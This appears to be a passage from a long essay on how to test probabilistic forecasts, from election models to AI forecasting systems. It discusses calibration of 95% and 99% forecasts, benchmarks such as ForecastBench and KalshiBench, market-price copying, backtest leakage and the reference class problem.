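Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts for control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. But these 95 comparisons all depend on the same two outcomes. Because the Democrats won both chambers, whichever forecaster gave them the higher chance on a given day scored better that day. Morris's comparison of individual races is better evidence because it uses many more outcomes, although those races also took place on one night.

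### How long a fair test would take

A calibrated forecaster who gave the favourite a 95% chance at every presidential election would expect one miss in 80 years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to recognise forecasting skill when elections happen only every four years.

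Grimmer and colleagues began by comparing a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, which matched FiveThirtyEight's record of three out of four, with a pundit who tosses a coin. To make the test easy, they assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead (0.75 × 0.5), a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied. They then asked how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

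| Share of winners the forecaster picks | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

They next compared probabilities instead of picks. They assumed that the favourite's true chance of winning is 89% in each election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden. A forecaster who always says 89% needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 50%. If the rival always says 85%, it takes 2,588 years.

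The second figure is so large because the Brier score is better for whichever forecast is closer to the share of favourites that have won. A forecaster who says 89% therefore beats one who says 85% only when more than 87% of favourites have won. If the true rate is 89%, it takes about 650 elections before the share is unlikely to fall below 87% by chance.

This method is less suitable for judging extreme forecasts. If the favourite wins a single election, a forecaster who said 99% will be ahead of one who said 95%. The favourite has a 99% chance of winning if the first forecaster is right and a 95% chance if the second is, so one result does little to show which of them is right. Anyone checking a 99% claim therefore needs a much longer record, of the length calculated earlier.

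Forecasting individual states doesn't solve the problem, because states share errors, which shrinks the effective sample size. Grimmer and colleagues tested this by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and using it to simulate 4,000 years of elections, which made every other forecast worse by construction. When they compared state-level Brier scores, it took 84 years of elections to separate the true model from The Economist's forecast, and 56 years to separate it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. When they compared errors in predicted electoral votes, The Economist's forecast was still not clearly worse after 4,000 years.

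In the real record, too, which type of forecast looks more accurate depends on the elections counted. Forecasts based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and how long a party has held power, missed the national vote share by an average of 0.3 points in 2016 and 2020, while forecasts based on polls missed by 1.2 points. Over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, the averages were almost equal, at 1.0 for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that forecasters have too little evidence for their claims of superior skill.

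### Vote margins

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, agrees that nobody will be able to choose between reasonable forecasts by their accuracy alone, but objects to judging them only by who won, because forecasters also predict the size of the victory. A good model in 1984 would have predicted that Ronald Reagan would get about 60% of the two-party vote, which someone tossing a coin could not match. In a very close election, picking the winner is mostly luck.

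Margins are especially useful for testing extreme confidence because they can count against a forecast that picked the right winner. In the earlier example of a 2.5-point lead, one model assumes a typical error of 1 point and gives the leader a 99.4% chance, while another assumes 2.5 points and gives 84.1%. Suppose the leader wins by 6 points. Counting only the winner, the result favours the 99.4% model by 1.18 to 1. But the lead was off by 3.5 points, which should almost never happen if the typical error is 1 point. Comparing the heights of the two models' bell curves at that error favours the 84.1% model by about 69 to 1.

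If the cautious model is right, it typically takes about two elections' margins to favour it by 20 to 1, or about eight elections if only wins and losses are used. Margins help far less when the models are similar. Telling a typical error of 3 points from one of 2.5 would take about 80 elections, or more than 300 years. The calculation therefore supports Gelman's view that data can expose a bad model, and the view he shares with Grimmer and colleagues that data can't rank the good ones.

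Something like this happened to Focaldata in 2026. Its most likely result was 237 Democratic House seats, with a 90% chance of 225 to 251. Morris puts the actual number at 255 to 260, so the forecast was 18 to 23 seats too low. The same error in the other direction would have left the Democrats with 214 to 219 seats, and they needed 218 for a majority. The 99% forecast was right about the winner, but the seat count suggests it allowed for too little error. One election can't prove this, since the actual result should fall outside a good model's 90% range one time in ten.

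A miss can also count less against a forecast when the margin is narrow. Suppose traders gave Hong 95% because they expected her to win by 8 points, with a typical error of 5 points. If she lost by half a point, the error would be 1.7 standard deviations, which is unusual but not shocking. If she lost by 10 points, the error would be 3.6 standard deviations, which is almost impossible to reconcile with the forecast.

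Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that accurate vote shares don't justify the probabilities attached to them. If nobody can check the probabilities, they argue, nobody can know whether a day-to-day change in them is any more real than a pundit's musings. Gelman thinks this slightly overstates the problem. Their disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the vote margin provides a test of the main assumption behind the probability. That test is less useful for events without a margin, such as a coup.

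### Checks that need fewer elections

Forecasters can study polling errors in thousands of polls, including those for state and congressional races. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues cite a study of presidential, Senate and governors' races that found state polls missed by about twice their stated margin of error. Gelman argues that forecasters arrive at a 99% chance of a Clinton win by ignoring this kind of error. Someone could have rejected that forecast by checking its assumption about polling error, without needing centuries of presidential election results to test it.

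A model's less prominent forecasts can expose mistakes too. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the presidency even if he won California, one of the most Democratic states. But a Trump victory in California would almost certainly have been part of a national landslide, so Gelman, Hullman and colleagues inferred that the model had too little correlation between states. They could spot this two months before the election because they only had to compare the model's forecasts with one another.

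State results also make it easier to tell an informed forecast from a coin toss. In reply to Grimmer and colleagues, Morris pointed out that a coin-tosser doesn't know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic. He suggested comparing forecasts with a "smarter pundit" who expects each state to vote as it did last time. That comparison is harder and more relevant, since almost any serious forecaster will beat a coin toss in Wyoming.

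The economist Rajiv Sethi prefers to test a model against market prices. An imaginary trader buys and sells contracts whenever the model's probability differs from the market's, and the trader's profit measures how good the model is. Sethi expects a trader who followed coin tosses to lose a lot of money. The test compares the model only with that market's prices, so beating overconfident traders would not show that the model's 99% was right.

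A forecaster who expects new information to raise a probability should raise it now, so later changes in the forecast should be unpredictable. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), an account of The Economist's model, notes that a candidate's chance should therefore very rarely fall from 90% to 10%, and that a model that regularly produces such swings has a problem.

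If both the initial and later forecasts are correct, a candidate's chance of winning should fall from 90% to 10% at most about 11% of the time. Candidates with a 90% chance lose 10% of the time, and those who fall to 10% lose 90% of the time, so the probability of such a fall, multiplied by 0.9, cannot exceed 0.1. By the same reasoning, no more than 2% of correct 99% forecasts should ever fall to 50%, because half of the events that fall to 50% will not happen.

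This check can detect overconfidence before any of the events has settled. If an AI forecaster gives 99% to 200 unrelated questions and 15 of those forecasts later drop to 50%, its early forecasts were probably too extreme, since the limit implies about four. But passing proves little, because a system that never changes its forecasts will always pass, and so will one whose information contains a constant error. Clinton's lead in 2016 moved too little for Wang to notice the error in the polls. Focaldata's House forecast did move, from about 70% in early September to 99% on election day, but a rise of that size is normal because a calibrated forecast of 70% should end at 100% seven times out of ten.

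## Check the AI forecaster's record on its most confident forecasts

National elections are too rare to test a 99% forecast, but an AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, so in principle it can build a record long enough to test its most confident forecasts. But most published results measure average accuracy over all questions. They show that the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but few show how often events happen when a system gives them a 95% or 99% chance.

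### Overall skill

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters. All its questions concern the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while a program generates its "dataset questions" from regularly updated statistics, for example by asking whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

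The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, leading systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events.

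Cassi's system and the superforecasters may still differ in accuracy, even though their results were "statistically indistinguishable". If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time, but a modest real difference could easily produce the same result. The institute adds that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

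Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of leading bots both answered 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team scored −1.25 points per question (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 is a tie. A year earlier it had scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's next score as −0.26, again too close to zero to show which team was better.

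Because Metaculus uses log scores, these averages contain some information about extreme forecasts. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. Suppose the bots give 99% to an event, the professionals give it 90%, and it doesn't happen. The bots lose 230 points on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points. That is nearly twice the gap between the teams in spring, so the bot team can't have made many such mistakes without making up for them on other questions.

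However, the bot team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, so one bot's wild error has little effect on it. People who receive a 99% forecast usually get it from a single system. The top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did in summer.

In 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so luck plays a large part. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, one of the companies whose AI has done well in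 these contests. Short contests can also reward exaggerated forecasts, so a win is weak evidence that the winner's 99% forecasts are reliable.

Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how much this success declines outside "traditional" forecasting questions. A good record on interest rates and quarterly car deliveries may not carry over to an unprecedented treaty.

### Results above 90%

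*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* examines confident answers. It tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that settled in October and November 2025. The prompt contained only the question and its resolution rules, and the paper describes no search tool, so the models had to forecast without recent news.

| Model | Average confidence | Answers right | Reported average calibration gap | Wrong when over 90% confident |
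|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 12.0 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 28.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 29.8 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 39.5 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 29.7 points | 32.4% |

Fewer than 10% of answers given with over 90% confidence should be wrong, but the models got between 15% and 32% of them wrong. The samples are small, and Claude gave only about 50 such answers. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%, but even the low end of that range is above 10%.

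The reported calibration gaps are less trustworthy. The prompt called for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The paper's calculation treats a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". As a result, the paper reports that 34% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were right, when the correct figure is about 72%. For DeepSeek, it reports 31% instead of about 85%.

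Kimi and Qwen made the same substitution less often, and Claude mostly followed the instruction. The gaps of 28 to 40 points for the other four models are therefore probably much too large. Comparing average confidence with the share of right answers avoids the problem, and on that measure the models were overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points. The substitution also weakens the paper's conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because that conclusion relies heavily on GPT-5.2's 40-point gap.

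*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a much better result for OpenAI's o3. On prediction-market questions, o3 often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it was almost always right when it did. Its mid-range forecasts were no better calibrated than a weaker model's, so its advantage came largely from the extremes. But "almost always right" could mean 95% or 99% of the time, and each of the two ranges spans ten percentage points.

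In a third test, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, with and without web search. It found no consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did as well as bookmakers' closing odds, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498.

Alur and colleagues, by contrast, found too little confidence, which is why they extremise their system's forecasts.

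### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from the information the models had. A model without search can be very confident in a forecast based on outdated information, and search made a very large difference in Alur and colleagues' test on market questions. It mattered less in football, where it improved the average Brier score only from 0.535 to 0.512, probably because national teams' strength changes slowly. Models with access to search also don't always use it. Schröder and colleagues' models searched in 84.5% of the cases where they could, and one searched in only 48.4%.

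Football also produces few near-certain results. Schröder and colleagues scored the probabilities of a win, draw and loss together, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Well-calibrated 99% forecasts would average about 0.02. The models and the bookmakers averaged about 0.5, so most matches must have been far from settled in advance. Good calibration on such matches shows that models can recognise uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about how reliable their 99% forecasts are.

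Another difference is that KalshiBench graded individual models, while the football calibration test averaged the probabilities of all seven. Averaging softens one model's extreme mistake, but it had little effect on overall accuracy in the football test because the models mostly agreed. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.943, so seven models predicting the same winner are much weaker evidence than seven independent forecasters doing so.

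An AI forecaster can be underconfident on most questions and still be overconfident when it gives 99%. Suppose that on most questions it gives 80% to events that happen 90% of the time. It also gives 99% to 120 other events. It understands 100 of these well, and 99 of them happen. It misreads the other 20, which are really toss-ups, and ten of them fail to happen. Its 99% forecasts then fail 11 times in 120, or about 9% of the time.

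### Confident but useful rankings

An AI model can also be overconfident about its own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, described earlier, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open mathematical problems. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems.

Part of the gap may exist because the model chose the problems itself. The researchers asked it for 100 open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and the highest numbers in a long list of rough estimates tend to be too high. Similarly, if a user asks an AI forecaster to search thousands of markets for its ten safest bets, those ten forecasts may come true less often than the system's other forecasts at the same probability.

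The model also tended to mistake a promising first step for a complete proof. It gave its highest probability, 90%, to a problem about minimal surfaces, but only reduced it to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. Similarly, an AI forecaster might correctly establish that a government supports a treaty and has the votes to pass it, then treat ratification as almost certain without considering whether the vote will happen before the deadline.

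Even so, the probabilities helped to identify the easier problems. The model solved 4 (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the 17. Football forecasts showed the same pattern. Schröder and colleagues asked the models to rate their overall confidence separately, and the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurred in 50% of the matches with the lowest confidence ratings and 73% of those with the highest.

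An AI forecaster's 99% may be good evidence that an event is more likely than one it puts at 80%, even if neither number is accurate. That ranking is enough to decide which risks to investigate first, but not to set an insurance premium, which depends on the probability itself.

### Questions the market has nearly settled

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on settled market questions. On half of the questions, the market price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system can get hundreds of confident forecasts right on such questions with little skill.

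The Brier score barely penalises exaggeration near 0% and 100%, so a system could also exaggerate badly on every nearly settled question and still keep its place in the ranking. If it gave 99.9% to events that happen 98% of the time, and half of all questions were like this, its average score would worsen by only 0.00018. In Dominus's figures, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions by 0.0047, 26 times as much.

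It is hard to beat the market by much on questions where the market is already confident. When the market gives 98% and the event happens, its Brier loss is 0.0004, so even a forecast of 100% improves on it by only 0.0004. A system that misreads the question and gives 30% loses 0.49. Dominus found that forecasters did worst relative to the market when the price was close to 0% or 100%, and best when it was close to 50%.

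The label "market question" can also make a test sound more like political forecasting than it is. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the claim of parity, points out that two of the institute's examples asked whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate data can answer both. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but anyone can check this objection by reading the questions.

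### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can therefore get a good score, and a good record on its 99% forecasts, by copying that price.

ForecastBench's staff tested simple language models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Their results use an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. By Dominus's calculation, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made the forecasts worse. The leading systems have research tools that these models lacked, so they may depend less on the price.

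Dominus's headline finding is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price in their prompts, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because the test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the price ForecastBench had supplied. Against the supplied price, Dominus finds that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, still about three-quarters, scored no better than they would have by copying it.

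Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each one's margin would be statistically significant in a single test, and Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The superforecasters also had the market price, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Copying is not only a problem with AI, and it can be sensible because a good market price contains useful information.

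*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a 2026 preprint from the company Vaticinus, analyses 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that leading models added almost no information to the market price. Superforecasters added far more, but that result is weak evidence because it comes from the only round available for them.

Two good forecasters with the same news should often agree, so a close match with the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. But Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompt, which is hard to explain without copying. It's still unclear whether the leading systems copy prices, because outside developers don't publish their prompts. The football models may also have used bookmakers' odds. The share of their explanations that mentioned odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher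 with search switched on.

Copying market prices matters most when a reader has a forecast for an event that no market covers. If a system took most of its past 99% forecasts from prices, a good record mainly shows that the markets were reliable at 99%. That record is weak evidence about a forecast the system had to make by itself, such as the chance of a treaty that nobody is betting on. The most relevant record would contain only forecasts the system made without access to a market price.

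### Human forecasts from 2024

ForecastBench's human comparison uses a single set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026. Even if they had given 99% to all 57 events and all 57 had happened, they would still be two short of the 59 straight successes needed to support a rate of 95%. Matching the superforecasters' average score therefore can't show that an AI forecaster's 99% is as good as theirs, because ForecastBench has hardly tested their 99% forecasts.

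The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. On the published index, the superforecasters' score for market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed. The score fell because the overall pool of questions, which ForecastBench uses to set the scale, had changed, so index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The adjustment still seems reasonable, because Dominus checked whether the mix of questions had favoured the humans and found almost no effect.

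Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, when teams that discuss and revise their forecasts usually do better. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI has matched the best human forecasting. In July 2026 Good Judgment also cited the professionals' "large margin" over bots on Metaculus, but that evidence is out of date because the spring and summer results have since reduced the margin to almost nothing.

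Its strongest example of human skill involves extreme confidence. The Financial Times compared superforecasters, an AI system and the market on US interest-rate decisions. A week before the September 2025 meeting, the AI listed market prices among its main guides. By Good Judgment's account, the superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% before catching up. Rates were cut, but that outcome favours a forecast of 100% over one of 92% by only 1.09 to 1.

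### Leakage in backtests

Developers often want a longer record than live forecasting can provide, so they run backtests, in which the system forecasts past events and is meant to use only information from before the forecast date. Later information can still reach the system, which researchers call leakage.

Later information can reach the forecaster through search. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a test in which a news search engine occasionally returned articles published after a question was created, even though the researchers had told it to return only earlier ones. Alur and colleagues found leaks in 1.65% of their own system's search results. At that rate, if leaks occur at random and the system reads 20 results per question, about 28% of questions will have at least one leak.

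The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Karger and colleagues warn that developers only estimate the date at which a model's training data ends, and that later training can add newer facts. Telling a model to pretend that it is still 2024 doesn't remove what it has learned about later events.

Leakage distorts the record most for the most confident forecasts, because a system that finds the answer will be almost certain of it. Suppose a backtest contains 100 questions on which the system finds a leaked answer and gives 99% to the right outcome. It also gives 99% to 50 other events without any leak, and 45 of them happen. Its 99% forecasts are then right 145 times out of 150 in the backtest, or 97%. In live use, where no answers are leaked, they come true 90% of the time.

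The average score can hide this. The 100 leaked questions might be only a tenth of the backtest, and so improve its average score only slightly, yet make up two-thirds of the 99% forecasts. Live forecasts with a public timestamp are therefore much better evidence for extreme confidence than a backtest of the same length. Schröder and colleagues met this standard by storing each of their football forecasts before kick-off, along with the prompt and model version, but few of those matches were close to certain.

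## Test the choice of comparison cases

Even an AI forecaster with a good live record can make large errors if it compares a new event with the wrong past cases. Several sets of past cases usually look relevant to a treaty or a coup, and their base rates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using the example of John Smith, an Englishman with consumption who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups. Nothing about him determines which group is the right one, so his doctor could put his chance of benefiting at 10% by counting him as an Englishman or at 90% by counting him as a consumptive.

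Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who interpreted probabilities as frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English consumptives in Madeira. But every added detail leaves fewer cases to count, until only Smith is left. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, defends the narrow class by showing that people can often estimate its frequency from data on a wider class that contains it. This helps less with Smith because his two classes only overlap, and their rates are compatible with almost any rate among English consumptives in Madeira.

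Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that reading probability as degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, even though a degree of belief doesn't require counting anything. Someone who asks only that beliefs be consistent with one another has no reference class problem, but they can give Smith any probability at all. They have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, so their probability is no guide to whether Smith should go. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies. Ramsey's test of a belief by the habit behind it has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the habit concerns yellow toadstools or toadstools in general.

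Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith's chance is 10% given that he is English and 90% given that he has consumption. The two statements don't conflict, but Smith still doesn't know what to do. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar objection in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities as beliefs about individual patients. The doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should count.

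*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a partial solution for people who make many predictions at once. Suppose two models forecast whether borrowers will repay 10,000 loans, and on 1,000 of them one model says 90% and the other 70%. Those 1,000 loans form a reference class, and once they fall due, their repayment rate shows which model needs correcting. Repeating this process removes most large disagreements between the models. According to the paper, though, statistics alone cannot solve the reference class problem for an individual case. The method could therefore improve an AI forecaster's probabilities for thousands of routine court rulings without helping much with an unprecedented treaty.

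### A US–China treaty

The treaty forecasts mentioned earlier, 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen, show how much depends on the class. Laplace's rule gives a simple way to turn a class into a probability. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability of success in the next case is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The rule treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. The counts in this table are invented. "Success" means an agreement with limits and checks like those in the proposed AI treaty.

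| Comparison class | Record | Probability by Laplace's rule | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations after a scare that rival powers shared | 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 11 to 1 |
| US–China agreements | 0 in 50 | 1.9% | 51 to 1 |
| Proposed arms-control treaties | 0 in 200 | 0.5% | 201 to 1 |

No class contains a success, yet the highest probability is about 17 times the lowest. Both AI forecasts fall inside that range, so these classes can't show that either is unreasonable. The two systems may have agreed because they compared the treaty with similar cases.

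A single success would double any of these probabilities, so the definition of success matters. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. This was a treaty between rivals after a shared scare, but it did not provide for inspectors on the ground. The class of ten gives 8.3% if success requires inspections and 16.7% if this treaty counts. The list also has to include scares that led to no treaty, because a researcher who starts from famous treaties and looks for the scares behind them will find a success rate of 100%.

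Years can also serve as comparison cases. The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979 and, in the 47 years through 2025, signed no treaty limiting their weapons and allowing inspections. Laplace's rule gives about a 2% chance of such a treaty in the next year and 17% in the next ten years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports the two treaty forecasts without a deadline, so a reader can't tell which of these figures to compare them with.

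This rule can't produce extreme probabilities from small classes. A class needs 98 failures and no successes to reach 1%, or the reverse to reach 99%. A common alternative adds half a case, instead of one, to both the successes and the failures, which roughly halves the three probabilities in the table. An AI forecaster that cites a dozen precedents for a 1% forecast must therefore also be relying on something else, such as reasoning about why the two governments would refuse.

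Alexander said he discounted the forecasts because people haven't tested AI forecasters on questions like the one about the treaty. He added that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, had outperformed superforecasters in predicting how AI would develop. But he also called his reaction "a bad look", because he complains in the same essay that other people will stubbornly refuse to trust AI forecasters, and he rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

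His doubt is reasonable, but he didn't apply it evenly. Whether colds would halve by 2040, which was given a 7% chance, was also a long-term question about a whole society, yet he found it encouraging that two systems and a human superforecaster agreed. One way to check for this bias is to ask whether he would have called the treaty outside the systems' range if they had given it 60%. If not, he was objecting to the answer rather than the type of question.

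### The outside view and the inside view

*Inside vs. outside view* traces the terms to a 1993 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Taking the outside view means starting from how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. Kahneman's best-known example was a team, including himself, that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After they made this estimate, a colleague recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

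Experiments support the outside view for ordinary tasks. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, students finished their work one day before the deadline on average, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

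People disagree about how far this lesson extends. The economist Robin Hanson applied it to the long-term future, including the arrival of advanced AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that no past situation was similar enough. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that the outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that people tend to choose looser analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the research they were discussing set no such requirement. In a later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people also say "outside view" to end an argument before anyone has examined the details. He calls the resulting exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis".

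The outside view is reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Christmas shopping passes this test, because Christmas comes every year and one student's shopping is much like another's. A treaty on AI fails it, because past arms-control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned, and this one would limit computing that private companies sell. But the inside view doesn't protect against wishful thinking. Someone who wants the treaty can imagine a detailed path to it just as easily as the students imagined their shopping.

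Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, found that people had stretched "outside view" to cover trends, expert surveys, gut feelings about bias and the thought that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved an actual reference class, and he recommended dropping the term because people were using its scientific reputation to support the other methods. One reviewer thought dropping it went too far, since people also misuse the word "truth", and suggested asking speakers what they mean. The same question helps when reading an AI forecaster's explanation. If the explanation refers to "the low base rate of such treaties", a reader should look for the list of treaties. If the system never made one, its low probability may reflect only that the idea sounds strange.

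### Forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts about AI can test the two views because many have now resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome favours the experts by |
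|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the four outcomes are not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single question.

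The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Over all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts may have expected more from technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

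An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, between 2021 and 2023, professional forecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

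The pattern continued in the 18 months of forecasts that Todd (2026) scored in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Leading forecasters had put the chance for that year at 5% only months earlier, and Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

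A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose where the trend begins, which is a form of the reference class problem. Todd's account of his own mistakes is a good example. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

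Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%, though the median was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI.

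Some extreme forecasts from the 2022 tournament have not yet been resolved. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

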